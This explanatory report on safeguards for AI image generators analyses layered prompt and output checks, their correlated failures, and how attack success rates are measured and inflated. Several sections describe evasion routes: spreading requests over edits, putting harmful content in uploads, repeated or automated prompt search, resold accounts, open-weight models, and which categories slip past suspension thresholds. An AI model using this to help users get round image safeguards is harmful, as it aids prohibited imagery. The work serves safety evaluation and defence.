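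Animation creates a similar problem within a single file. As Arab48 reports, OpenAI warns in its system card for Images 2.6 that a violation can come from the motion or order of the frames even if every frame is acceptable as a still. The company added controls for animated images, some stricter than its controls for stills, but acknowledged that violations involving motion remain hard to detect.

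To catch a request spread over several edits, a provider can run its checks on the earlier requests and pictures together with the latest request. This takes more computing time per request, and it fails if the user saves a picture and continues from another account, because the second conversation then begins with an ordinary upload.

### Putting the request into an uploaded image

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested whether image editors check the uploaded picture as carefully as the instruction. They used 660 pictures, half harmless and half containing violence, hate, sexual content or other risky material. They sent each picture with the same nine instructions to editors from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Three instructions were neutral, such as improving the brightness, three were to hide sensitive content, and three were requests for something harmful.

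Google's image editor refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions and OpenAI's refused 81.6%. When the picture was unsafe and the instruction neutral, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4% of requests. Once an instruction was harmful, the picture made almost no difference. OpenAI's editor allowed 18.5% of the harmful instructions on harmless pictures and 18.3% on unsafe ones. It also refused one harmful instruction every time but allowed another a third of the time, although OpenAI's moderation model gave both texts the same score. The researchers suspect the editor was reacting to particular words.

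Sexual content was the main exception. Across all nine instructions, OpenAI's editor allowed 60.4% of edits to the harmless pictures in that category but 14.8% of edits to the unsafe ones. For hate, it allowed about two thirds of both. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the many years developers have spent on nudity detectors. Judging hateful and political pictures depends more on context.

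A low refusal rate for neutral instructions is not always a failure. The researchers acknowledge that brightening a violent news photograph may create no new harm. They recorded only whether each editor accepted a request and did not judge the picture it returned. Refusing more often can also block useful edits. Both editors already rejected about a fifth of the requests to hide sensitive content in unsafe pictures, which a provider would presumably want to allow.

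The tested models are also older than the current ones, and OpenAI's was a small version of an earlier generator. The combined analysis in Images 2.5 is meant to address this weakness.

### Repetition and automated search

Users can try to evade the checks by submitting the same prompt repeatedly. A diffusion model starts each picture from new random noise, so a prompt that gives an acceptable picture on one attempt can give a prohibited one on the next. Repetition mainly tests the output check, because a prompt that has passed the prompt check once will usually pass again, while each new picture may be a prohibited one that the output check misses.

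Suppose a prompt yields a prohibited picture on one attempt in five and the output check catches 90% of those pictures. One attempt in 50 then succeeds, and if attempts are independent, 50 of them give a 64% chance of at least one success. But the user triggers an average of nine blocks for every prohibited picture that gets through, so a provider that counts blocks can suspend the account before many do. The number of attempts needed in practice could be much higher or lower, because an output check may catch nearly all pictures of one kind of scene and very few of another.

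Users can automate the search for a wording that gets past the checks. Software submits a request, records whether the system refused it or what picture came back, and uses the result to choose the next wording. Refusals also help guide the search, particularly if the provider reveals which check caused them.

What an attacker knows about the model strongly affects how they can try to evade the checks. Someone who has a model's weights can calculate how a small change in wording would affect the picture, without sending anything to a provider. An outsider attacking a hosted model has to learn from the system's responses, which usually takes many requests and so exposes the account to review. How well automated search performs against the full set of safeguards depends heavily on how many attempts the provider allows.

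### Going round the provider

Stolen or resold access weakens account-level enforcement, though the prompt and output checks still apply. The account's record belongs to its owner or mixes requests from many customers, so the provider has more trouble finding a pattern that identifies one persistent user. Suspension is also less effective because the person making the requests can move to another account. Providers can look for sudden changes in how someone uses an account, but they risk locking out honest customers who travel or share a work subscription.

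Yang and colleagues measured what a user gains from an unguarded model by testing one of Alibaba's image editors in two forms. When they ran the open-weight model on their own computers, it accepted all 5,940 requests. Alibaba's hosted service, which is based on the same model, blocked only 6.8% of requests overall, but 61.9% of the edits to unsafe sexual pictures. A user who downloaded the model would avoid these blocks, but would need some technical skill and access to suitable hardware. The researchers used two high-end graphics processors and estimated that renting them for all the requests would cost about $85, or less than two cents per picture.

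## Why are several checks harder to beat than one?

A disguised prompt may get past the prompt check but still produce a picture that the output check blocks. Adding a second check helps most when the two checks rarely miss the same cases.

### The product rule

Suppose that check A misses 10% of prohibited pictures and check B misses 20%. If the misses are independent, so that a miss by A makes a miss by B neither more nor less likely, the chance that both miss is the product of the two rates:

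chance that both miss = 10% × 20% = 2%

Several mediocre checks can be very strong together if they fail independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten protections against harm from an AI system, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, they fail together 10% of the time, so ten protections are no better than one.

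Real checks usually fall somewhere between these extremes. A more general formula covers all of them:

chance that both miss = A's miss rate × B's miss rate among the cases that A missed

Two checks have correlated failures when they miss the same cases more often than chance would predict. If B missed half of the cases that A missed, instead of 20%, then 5% of prohibited pictures would get past both checks instead of 2%. A alone would let 10% through, so B would still be worth having. Correlation shrinks the benefit of a second check, but some benefit remains as long as the second blocks anything that the first lets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) make the same point about safeguards for text models in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*

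### How the checks in ChatGPT Images 2.0 overlap

OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 gives enough detail to compare the product rule with results from a real stack of checks. In the test described earlier, an automated judge labelled 685 pictures as violations. The output check caught 598 of them, and the prompt check would have caught 529. The other entries in this table follow from the card's figures.

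| | Prompt check caught | Prompt check missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output check caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Output check missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The output check alone would have let through 87 of the 685 prohibited pictures. Adding the prompt check reduced that to 27, a cut of more than two thirds. The prompt check missed 156 (22.8%) of all the prohibited pictures, so if the two checks missed pictures independently, about 20 would be expected to get past both (87 × 156 ÷ 685). The prompt check missed 31.0% of the pictures that the output check missed, so the two sets of misses overlap slightly more than they would by chance. The correlation between them is only about 0.08, where 0 means independence and 1 means that the checks always miss the same pictures.

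Even this small overlap is uncertain. If the checks were independent, chance would still produce a gap of at least seven pictures about one time in 20. In thinking mode, there is almost no gap. The judge found 464 prohibited pictures, of which the output check caught 357 and the prompt check caught 222. Both checks missed the same 58 pictures, and the product rule predicts about 56. But OpenAI had to run the same prompts more than once to collect that many violations, and pictures from the same prompt tend to be alike, so these 464 are weaker evidence than 464 pictures from different prompts would be.

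A low correlation is plausible because the two checks use different evidence. But they may both miss the same pictures more often than the table shows, because the judge was also an AI model. If the judge missed the same kinds of prohibited pictures as the checks, it would have labelled some of them acceptable, and the table would not count them as joint misses.

OpenAI also fixed its list of difficult prompts in advance, so nobody reworded a request after a refusal. An adaptive attacker would concentrate on requests like those behind the 27 joint misses. In the later card for Images 2.5, OpenAI states that its findings apply only to a fixed test set. That card gives only the final outcome of each prompt, so outsiders can't use it to calculate how much the newer checks overlap.

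### Safer generation as another layer

A generator that is less likely to produce prohibited pictures is also a layer, and the same system card shows its effect separately. Thinking mode produced prohibited pictures much less often than the ordinary mode, but the share of attempts that got one past all the safeguards was nearly the same in both modes. The general formula, extended to three steps, shows why.

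| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that produced a prohibited picture | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Of those, missed by the output check | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Of those, also missed by the prompt check | 31.0% | 54.2% |
| Attempts that got a prohibited picture through | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Both checks caught a smaller share of the prohibited pictures from thinking mode. The output check's recall fell from 87.3% to 76.9%, and the prompt check's fell from 77.2% to 47.8%. If the two checks together had kept their ordinary recall of 96.1%, a prohibited picture would have got through in about 0.26% of attempts in thinking mode, less than a third of the actual rate.

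The most likely explanation is that thinking mode mostly avoids the violations that are easiest to recognise, so the remaining ones are harder for every layer to catch. Thinking mode can also search the web and make several pictures from one prompt, which may make some of its pictures harder to judge. Either way, the safer generator and the checks overlap much more in the violations they stop than the two checks do with each other. Multiplying 6.7% by the old miss rate would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of safer generation.

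### How hard cases defeat several checks

Checks can have correlated failures even if nothing connects them, because some requests are hard for all of them. Suppose a tenth of prohibited requests are hard and the rest are easy. Two checks each miss 5% of the easy requests and 80% of the hard ones, and their misses are independent within each group.

Each check misses 12.5% of requests overall (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80%). The product rule therefore predicts that both will miss 12.5% × 12.5%, or about 1.6%. The true figure is

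0.9 × (5% × 5%) + 0.1 × (80% × 80%) = 6.6%

Nearly all the requests that both checks miss are hard ones. An attacker who sends only hard requests gets past both checks 64% of the time, even though neither check has changed.

Adding more checks of the same kind helps little. With ten of them, about 1% of requests still get through, compared with the roughly one in a billion that the product rule predicts. An attacker who sends only hard requests succeeds 11% of the time.

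Some requests are hard to judge because neither the text nor the picture can establish a key fact, such as whether the person shown consented to an edit. Checks can also fail together because of how developers build them. Two classifiers trained on the same labelled pictures will probably both be weak on types of harm that are rare in those pictures, and both may learn the same labelling mistakes.

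Several checks can all miss the same picture if they share an encoder. Many older output checks classify the embedding that CLIP produces from a picture. If CLIP gives a prohibited picture and a harmless one nearly the same embedding, no classifier that works only from that embedding can reliably tell them apart.

In Images 2.0, the same safety reasoning model judges both the inputs and the finished picture. The provider can therefore strengthen both checks by improving one model. But if the model misinterprets a rule, it may make the same mistake in both checks.

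### What engineers learned from redundant software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago when they tried to make software more reliable through redundancy. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. They hoped that teams working apart would make different mistakes.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work isn't enough. They imagined a large population of programmers who could write the program. For each possible input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of those programmers whose version would fail on it, so θ measures how hard the input is. If two versions come from programmers chosen at random, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that arise in use gives

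chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what the product rule predicts, and the second is the variance in difficulty across inputs. This variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that comes up in practice is equally hard. Otherwise, versions written in complete isolation will fail together more often than the product rule predicts. In the example with easy and hard requests, the variance is about 5.1%, the difference between 1.6% and 6.6% before rounding.

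The model also applies to safeguards, with one difference in their favour. Under majority voting, extra versions can make a wrong result more likely on inputs that most programmers get wrong. In a safeguard stack, any check can block a picture, so adding a check never increases the chance that a prohibited picture gets through if the other checks stay the same. The added check may increase over-refusal.

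In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether real programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests to enter the experiment.

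Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million further tests and compared its answers with those of a program they had checked thoroughly. The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, two or more versions failed. If the versions had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight versions failed.

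About half of the 45 faults the researchers found appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give a wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. Other programmers overlooked one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from different universities also had faults in common. When the researchers asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

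Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. In the original paper, Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalising from one small program written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded that redundancy may help less than the product rule suggests, not that it is useless, and that designers should look for common causes of failure instead of relying on chance to provide variety.

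Testing cannot easily show whether checks fail independently when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in software that must almost never fail. Similarly, the provider of a large image generator would need about three million representative tests without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than one request in a million gets through. OpenAI's test used 3,112 prompts. Multiplying the miss rates of separate checks to reach such a low estimate assumes the independence that the provider needs to demonstrate.

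### Choosing checks with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, argue that probability is the right way to describe a defender's uncertainty about which attack will come next. They are responding to some security specialists who have objected to using probabilities at all, since an attacker acts deliberately. They apply this approach to systems that detect intruders on computer networks.

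Their formula allows the two systems to find different attacks hard. If θA(x) and θB(x) are the chances that systems A and B miss attack x, then

chance that both miss = A's average miss rate × B's average miss rate + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It can be zero even if difficulty varies, and it can be negative if B is strong where A is weak. When it is negative, two checks do better than the product rule predicts. This is impossible in Eckhardt and Lee's model because all its versions come from the same population of programmers.

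Littlewood and Strigini distinguish several ways to make systems fail differently. Designers can keep the systems separate so that one cause is less likely to damage both. For image safeguards, this could mean training two classifiers on different data. Designers can also require different methods, for instance by pairing a classifier with a language model that applies a written policy. If they know one check's weaknesses in detail, they can choose another that is especially good at catching what the first tends to miss, which Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity.

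The two best checks may therefore not make the best pair. In the earlier example, each check missed 12.5% of all requests, and the pair missed 6.6%. Suppose the provider replaces one of them with a check that misses 20% of requests, whether easy or hard. The new check is worse on its own, but the pair now misses only 2.5%, and an attacker who sends only hard requests succeeds 16% of the time instead of 64%.

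To find such pairs, a provider has to measure each check separately on each type of attack, because an average can hide a serious weakness. The average also depends on the mix of attacks, which attackers control. The sexual-image detector and Q16, compared earlier, complement each other on pornography and gore, but a provider that also wanted to block logos would need a third check.

Splitting attacks into narrow types also makes it easier to calculate how often both checks miss. If at least one check has a constant miss rate within a type, the covariance for that type is zero, and the chance that both miss is the product of their miss rates. The provider can then add up the results for all the types, weighted by how common each is. Even without a constant miss rate, the chance that both checks miss an attack of a given type cannot exceed the lower of their two miss rates for that type.

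OpenAI's figures for the separate layers of Images 2.0 combine all categories of prohibited content. The slight overlap in what the checks miss might come partly from a few categories that are difficult for both. Separate figures for each category, such as violence or sexual content, would show whether it does.

### Tests of combined safeguards for text models

The most systematic comparisons of safeguard combinations come from text models, where the output check examines text rather than images. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) started with 19 attacks and 15 defences, then tested combinations of defences against five attacks that worked well on undefended models. They counted an attack as successful on a harmful request if any attempt within a fixed limit worked. No single defence was best in every respect, but combinations did considerably better than the individual defences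 in them.

Among guards that screen the model's answers, Llama Guard 3 reduced attack success by an average of 67.0% and WildGuard by 70.8%. Using both raised the reduction to 83.7%, and adding two more guards raised it only to 87.6%. The next table compares some of the measured reductions with what the product rule predicts from the separate results. The predictions are rough because the published figures are averages over several attacks, and each attack allowed more than one attempt.

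| Combination | Measured reduction | Product-rule prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on answers | 83.7% | 90.4% |
| Four guards on answers | 87.6% | 97.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and a perplexity filter, on prompts | 69.6% | 62.8% |
| Two guards on prompts and two on answers | 94.6% | 97.1% |

Together, the four guards on answers let through more than four times as many attacks as the product rule predicts, probably because they are all language models doing much the same job. The small classifier Prompt Guard 2 and the perplexity filter did better together than predicted. The filter flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, such as strings of random characters. Alone, it reduced attack success by only 19.2%, but it seems to have stopped attacks that Prompt Guard 2 tended to miss. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this kind of pairing, although Luo and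 Han found it by testing combinations.

Placing guards at different stages also seems to help, although the evidence is mixed. Two guards on prompts and two on answers achieved a 94.6% reduction, compared with 87.6% for four guards on answers and 95.4% for four on prompts. The split arrangement lowered a quality score for ordinary answers by 7.8% instead of 11.5%.

The strongest stack that Luo and Han recommend combines two prompt guards, a safety reminder added to the user's prompt, and three guards on the answer. It reduced attack success by 97.4% on the two older models used to select it, and lowered the quality score by 9.2%. On newer small models from OpenAI and Google, with a largely different set of harmful requests, the reductions were 100% and 96.3%. These results are encouraging, but every attack was a single message, and the researchers chose the attacks because they succeeded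 against undefended models. An attacker who targeted the full stack might do better.

Alotaibi and Ahmed examined why safeguards for text models fail together. They tested seven safeguards on two small open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests and automated attacks optimised separately against each safeguard. Some requests are easier than others to get a model to answer, whichever safeguard is in place, so attacks on two safeguards can succeed for the same requests even if the safeguards share no weakness. To measure this effect, the researchers ran the same attack several times against the main model with no safeguard. The runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62.

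None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly higher than that. When the researchers accounted for how easily the undefended model would answer each request, 71% of the association disappeared among the pairs that did not include the guard model, a classifier that screens prompts and answers. Much of the apparent overlap therefore came from differences among the requests, which is consistent with Eckhardt and Lee's model. The safeguards may still share weaknesses, but the experiment wasn't precise enough to identify any.

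The number of layers was a poor guide to how well the model was protected. On the main model, the guard model reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 74% to 3%. A safeguard that votes over slightly altered copies of the prompt reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no detectable difference. A stack with all seven would therefore depend heavily on the guard model.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the whole stack and compared the result with an estimate from tests of each safeguard alone. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got through than estimated. Safeguards in a stack run in sequence, so one that alters a prompt changes what the next one receives. A provider can miss such effects unless it tests all the layers together, in the order its product uses them.

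## Can published attack success rates be trusted?

Researchers usually sum up a test of a safeguard stack in one attack success rate, but the published rates for the same generator can differ widely. Two papers from 2025 reported rates of 31% and 86% for attacks on OpenAI's DALL·E 3. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) reran the attack that had scored 31% and found a prohibited picture in 0.3% of attempts. Part of that gap comes from how each team counted and judged its results, and the safeguards may also have changed between the tests.

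### What counts as an attempt

Testers can calculate an image generator's attack success rate per picture, per prompt, or per prompt tried several times. In one of Kharlapenko and colleagues' runs, 5 of 75 prompts (6.7%) led to a prohibited picture, but 2.9% of the pictures were prohibited. Both rates are correct. The rate per prompt is more useful for judging what a persistent user can get, and the rate per picture is more useful for estimating how many prohibited pictures a generator will produce.

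Studies also differ in how many tries they allow per request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison of two attacks on a text model, in which the newer attack scored 89% and the older one 31%. The newer attack had 392 tries at each request and needed one success, while the older one was scored on a single response. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries, so the comparison can't show which attack is better.

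Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to a text model 50 times each. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study tried the same requests once each on that model and got 31%. It also tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries per request, and most scored below 60% on the model. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a complicated attack should at least beat repeating the plain request the same number of times.

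### Which rules, and which version of the safeguards

Many studies take their prompts from public collections whose labels can be badly wrong. Jin and colleagues asked people to relabel I2P, a widely used set of 4,703 prompts for testing image generators. The reviewers judged 36.3% of the prompts to be safe or irrelevant. They classed another 35.1% as copyright problems, a category the original labels didn't include. They classed only 122 prompts as sexual.

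Harmless prompts in a test set can raise or lower the attack success rate, depending on what the study counts as a success. They raise it if the study counts every prompt that gets past the checks, because a good check should let harmless prompts through. They lower it if the study counts only prohibited pictures, because harmless prompts rarely produce any.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar problem in a set of test requests for text models, which another team had based on companies' usage policies. One request labelled harmful asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that complied with all ten requests about political activities would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy on only one of them. The team that wrote the requests still presented a success rate above 80% in that category as a failure of OpenAI's models.

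A success rate also applies to only one configuration of the safeguards. Kharlapenko and colleagues placed an open-weight generator behind OpenAI's moderation model and varied only its blocking threshold. Attack software trained at a lenient threshold produced prohibited pictures in up to 13.0% of its attempts at that threshold and in none at a strict one. Providers of hosted models can change such thresholds without notice.

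Even a single company can publish different failure rates for the same generator. OpenAI's April 2026 card for Images 2.0 gives a rate of 0.9%, but in September, when OpenAI used Images 2.0 as the baseline for Images 2.5, it reported 1.64%. OpenAI does not explain the difference, and may have changed the prompts, the grading or the safeguards. A reader who compared the April rate for Images 2.0 with the September rate of 1.09% for the larger Images 2.5 model would wrongly conclude that protection had got worse.

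### An audit of the judges

Most studies use a program to judge whether a picture breaks the rules. Kharlapenko and colleagues checked several of these programs against about 1,300 pictures labelled by members of their own team. The labellers sorted the pictures into three groups (no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit violation), and only explicit violations counted as successful attacks.

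The table shows results for nudity on three commercial generators. Precision is the share of pictures flagged by a judge that people also labelled as violations, and recall is again the share of violations caught. NudeNet is an open-source nudity detector, CLIP-NSFW is a classifier that works on CLIP embeddings, and InternVL2 is a multimodal model. The researchers gave detailed written criteria to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer multimodal model from Google.

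| Judge (precision / recall) | Leonardo.ai | DALL·E 3 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 88% / 55% | 67% / 8% | 71% / 24% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 70% / 95% | 25% / 11% | 63% / 57% |
| InternVL2 | 70% / 83% | 35% / 79% | 33% / 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% / 76% | 67% / 70% | 68% / 71% |

NudeNet missed more than nine in ten violations in images from DALL·E 3. InternVL2 found nearly all the violations in images from GPT-Image-2, but two thirds of the images it flagged were not violations. CLIP-NSFW missed many violations in DALL·E 3 images, and many of the images it flagged were not violations.

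All the older judges did much better on Leonardo.ai than on DALL·E 3, where prohibited pictures were harder to obtain. The violations that get past stricter safeguards are probably subtler, and so harder for a judge to recognise. Precision also depends on how common violations are. They made up just over half of the labelled pictures from Leonardo.ai but less than a third of those from DALL·E 3, so a larger share of the DALL·E 3 pictures were harmless ones that a judge could flag by mistake.

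Other researchers have also found nudity detectors unreliable. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025), a detector labelled between 58% and 73% of pictures correctly, depending on the dataset, and missed nudity far more often than it raised false alarms. The balance between the two errors depends partly on the detector's threshold. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) set NudeNet's threshold above the default because lower settings raised too many false alarms. Two studies that use the same detector at different thresholds can therefore count different images as nude.

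The audit also has weaknesses. Some of its samples are small. The GPT-Image-2 set, for example, contained 21 violations, and NudeNet caught about five of them. NudeNet's recall on well-guarded generators is 4–8% in the paper's text but 5–24% in its table. The team also chose many of the pictures by their Gemini scores and took extra from the high-scoring group, so the judges' precision could be quite different in an ordinary test.

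The labellers agreed only moderately. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 to 0.57 for nudity and 0.24 to 0.38 for violence, self-injury, suicide and hate. They had little guidance, and some pictures are ambiguous, such as one with a red liquid that could be blood or something harmless. When people disagree this much, some of a judge's apparent errors are disagreements about the rules.

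### What happened to the earlier success rates

Kharlapenko and colleagues used Gemini to rescore the output of earlier attacks. In one run on an open-weight generator, the original type of judge had counted 55 of 75 prompts (73.3%) as successes, while Gemini counted 5 (6.7%).

The attack with the published success rate of 31% was tested in a similar way on DALL·E 3. It succeeded on 17 of 33 prompts (52%) according to NudeNet, while Gemini classified only three of 990 pictures (0.3%) as prohibited. These percentages exaggerate the drop because the first is per prompt and the second is per picture. Three pictures can come from at most three prompts, so the rate per prompt fell from 52% to at most 9%.

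NudeNet's false alarms were much more common in this run than expected from its 67% precision in the audit, probably because the attack software had used NudeNet's classifications as its reward during training. The software could improve its score by making pictures that NudeNet wrongly flagged, which is easier than getting a real violation past the safeguards.

Poor judges don't fully explain the high published success rates, though. Three older attacks scored between 92% and 100% when the team reproduced them on open-weight generators, close to the published figures. All three scored zero on DALL·E 3, even with their original judges. Their published success came mostly from the weak protection of the models they were tested on, and OpenAI may also have blocked some of the prompts that once worked.

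The reproductions may also have been weaker than the original attacks. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe them as best-effort. The 31% attack was originally tested on ten hand-picked, unpublished prompts, so the team substituted 33 others. The 86% attack had no usable public code, so the team built its own version from the paper.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome. They work for White Circle, an AI security company, and their paper introduces a new attack, with success rates of up to 13% after human review. That attack looks better by comparison if earlier attacks score near zero. The audit is still good evidence that the older judges are unreliable on well-guarded generators, but it is weaker evidence that the earlier attacks never worked.

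Text models have the same problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, and people rated only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judges did little better than chance at telling those 1,437 from the rest. Attacks that generate many answers and keep the one most likely to count as harmful gained most from these errors, because every extra answer is another chance for a false positive.

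### How a weak judge inflates a low rate

False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the rate that a judge will report on average:

reported rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable pictures that the judge wrongly flags. Suppose a test produces 1,000 pictures, of which 10 are prohibited, and the judge has 90% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate. It flags 9 of the prohibited pictures and about 50 of the 990 acceptable ones. The reported attack success rate is 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate of 1%, and the judge's precision is only about 15%.

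If 300 of the 1,000 pictures were prohibited, the same judge would report 30.5%, close to the true rate of 30%. A judge can therefore work well on an unprotected model but be useless on a well-protected one. Repeated tries increase the error. If each prompt gets ten tries and one flagged picture counts as a success, this judge would report success for about 40% of prompts even if no picture broke the rules, assuming its errors are independent.

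A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, together with a confidence interval. But when the true rate is low, a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. In the example, a researcher who believed the false-alarm rate was 4% when it was actually 5% would estimate a true rate of about 2.2%, more than double the real one.

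The judge's error rates can also differ between generators. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that applying one set of error rates to several models can make the worse model appear better, with high apparent confidence. When violations are rare, the safest method is to have people review every picture the judge flags. This removes false alarms, but it can't recover violations the judge missed.

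### How OpenAI grades its own tests

For Images 2.0, OpenAI set its automated grader to reason at length, collected ten judgements and used their consensus. Repetition helps if the grader sometimes judges the same difficult picture differently, but much less if it misinterprets a rule, because it will probably make the same mistake all ten times.

The card doesn't give the grader's precision or recall against human labels, and OpenAI acknowledges in its later card for Images 2.5 that the automated labels may contain errors. Small errors could matter a lot. The grader passed 2,427 of the 3,112 pictures from the ordinary mode. If 1% of the passed pictures were violations that the checks also missed, the number of prohibited pictures getting through would rise from 27 to about 51.

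*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test for text models, gives more information about how its judges were checked. Its developers compared candidate judges with human labels on 859 responses. Nine people labelled the first 40 so the developers could measure agreement, and one person labelled the rest. The set is modest and contains no examples of two attacks that the developers added later.

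OpenAI's headline figure for Images 2.0 is "safe output", the share of attempts that ended in either an acceptable picture or a block. Thinking mode scored 99.2%, but it would have scored 93.3% with the checks switched off, because it seldom produces a prohibited picture. The checks missed 12.5% of the pictures that did break the rules.

Published rates also depend on which prompts the provider chooses. In OpenAI's 2025 test of GPT-4o's image generator, the rate of prohibited output with all safeguards on was 2.9% for red-teamers' prompts but 6.8% for prompts resembling everyday use. A third set, written by a model, gave 2.5%, which OpenAI took as a sign that its policies worked consistently because it was close to the red-teamers' result. A company that published only one of the two lower rates would have reported less than half the rate found with the everyday prompts.

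Results for a single category may also rest on very few prompts. In the Images 2.5 test, no extremist picture got past the safeguards, but the published percentages are consistent with as few as 39 prompts in that category. If there were only 39, safeguards that fail on 7% of such prompts would still have about a 6% chance of showing no failures.

### What to look for in a reported rate

- The report should state what one attempt is, how many tries each prompt had, and the raw counts behind the percentage.
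- It should define success. Getting past a filter is much easier than getting a prohibited picture that matches the request.
- The prompts should really break the rules in question, and there should be separate results for each category.
- The generator's version, the safeguard settings and the test date should all be there, since an old result may describe a stack that no longer exists.
- The judge's precision and recall should come from human labels on pictures from the same generator and the same kind of attack. If the rate is only a few per cent, people should have reviewed the successes.
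- A new attack should be compared with plain repetition, and a new defence with the same system without it, including how many harmless requests each version refuses.
- It should be clear who ran the test and whether they sell the safeguard or invented the attack.

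## What happens when the attacker adapts?

Even a carefully measured attack success rate describes only the requests the testers tried. An adaptive attacker can keep trying, learn from each result, and concentrate on the requests that the safeguards handle worst. These tactics raise the chance of success in different ways, and a defense that limits one may do little about the others.

### Repetition

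For n independent attempts, each with chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows what the larger Images 2.5 model's 1.09% failure rate on OpenAI's test would mean for someone who kept trying.

| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 42% |
| 100 | 67% |
| 274 | 95% |

A user who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about two times in three. If the safeguards' failure rate were halved, the user could restore the same odds by making about twice as many attempts. Someone typing requests by hand might give up first, but someone using software would only have to wait longer, and generators are getting faster. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) describes the version released on 4 November as 50% faster than before.

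Real attempts are not independent, because the 1.09% is an average over many different prompts. Some may succeed often and most may never succeed. Suppose that 5% of requests each succeed 21.8% of the time and the other 95% always fail. The average is still 1.09%, but someone who picks one request at random and repeats it 100 times now has only about a 5% chance of success, since that request probably always fails. Someone who tries 100 different requests, each chosen at random, still has a 67% chance.

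The formula therefore gives an upper bound on how often simple repetition succeeds. When requests differ in difficulty, repeating a randomly chosen one succeeds less often than the formula predicts from the average rate.

In the same example, knowing where the weak spots are helps an attacker far more than making more random requests. An attacker who finds one and keeps using it will get about 22 prohibited pictures from the next 100 attempts, compared with about one from 100 random requests. An attacker who knows a weak spot from the start, perhaps because another user shared it, has a 91% chance of succeeding within ten attempts.

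### What suspension does to the odds

A provider can reduce n by suspending accounts that trigger too many blocks. Suppose it suspends an account at the tenth block. Acceptable pictures don't count towards the limit and don't give the attacker what they want, so only the ratio of blocks to successes matters:

chance of success before suspension = 1 − (blocked ÷ (blocked + got through))¹⁰

The next table applies this to the larger Images 2.5 model's results on OpenAI's test, assuming that each attempt uses a new random prompt of the same kind.

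| Type of prompt | Blocked | Got a prohibited picture through | Chance of success before the tenth block |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 21.9% | 1.09% | 38% |
| Sexual content | 89.1% | 0.52% | 6% |
| Violence and gore | 16.3% | 0.64% | 32% |
| Criminal wrongdoing | 10.2% | 2.86% | 92% |

Across all categories, the tenth block would come after about 46 attempts on average. Suspension works best for sexual content, where the safeguards blocked about 170 prompts for every one that got through. It would hardly protect against pictures that help with crime, because there were fewer than four blocks for each success and most of the other prompts led to acceptable pictures.

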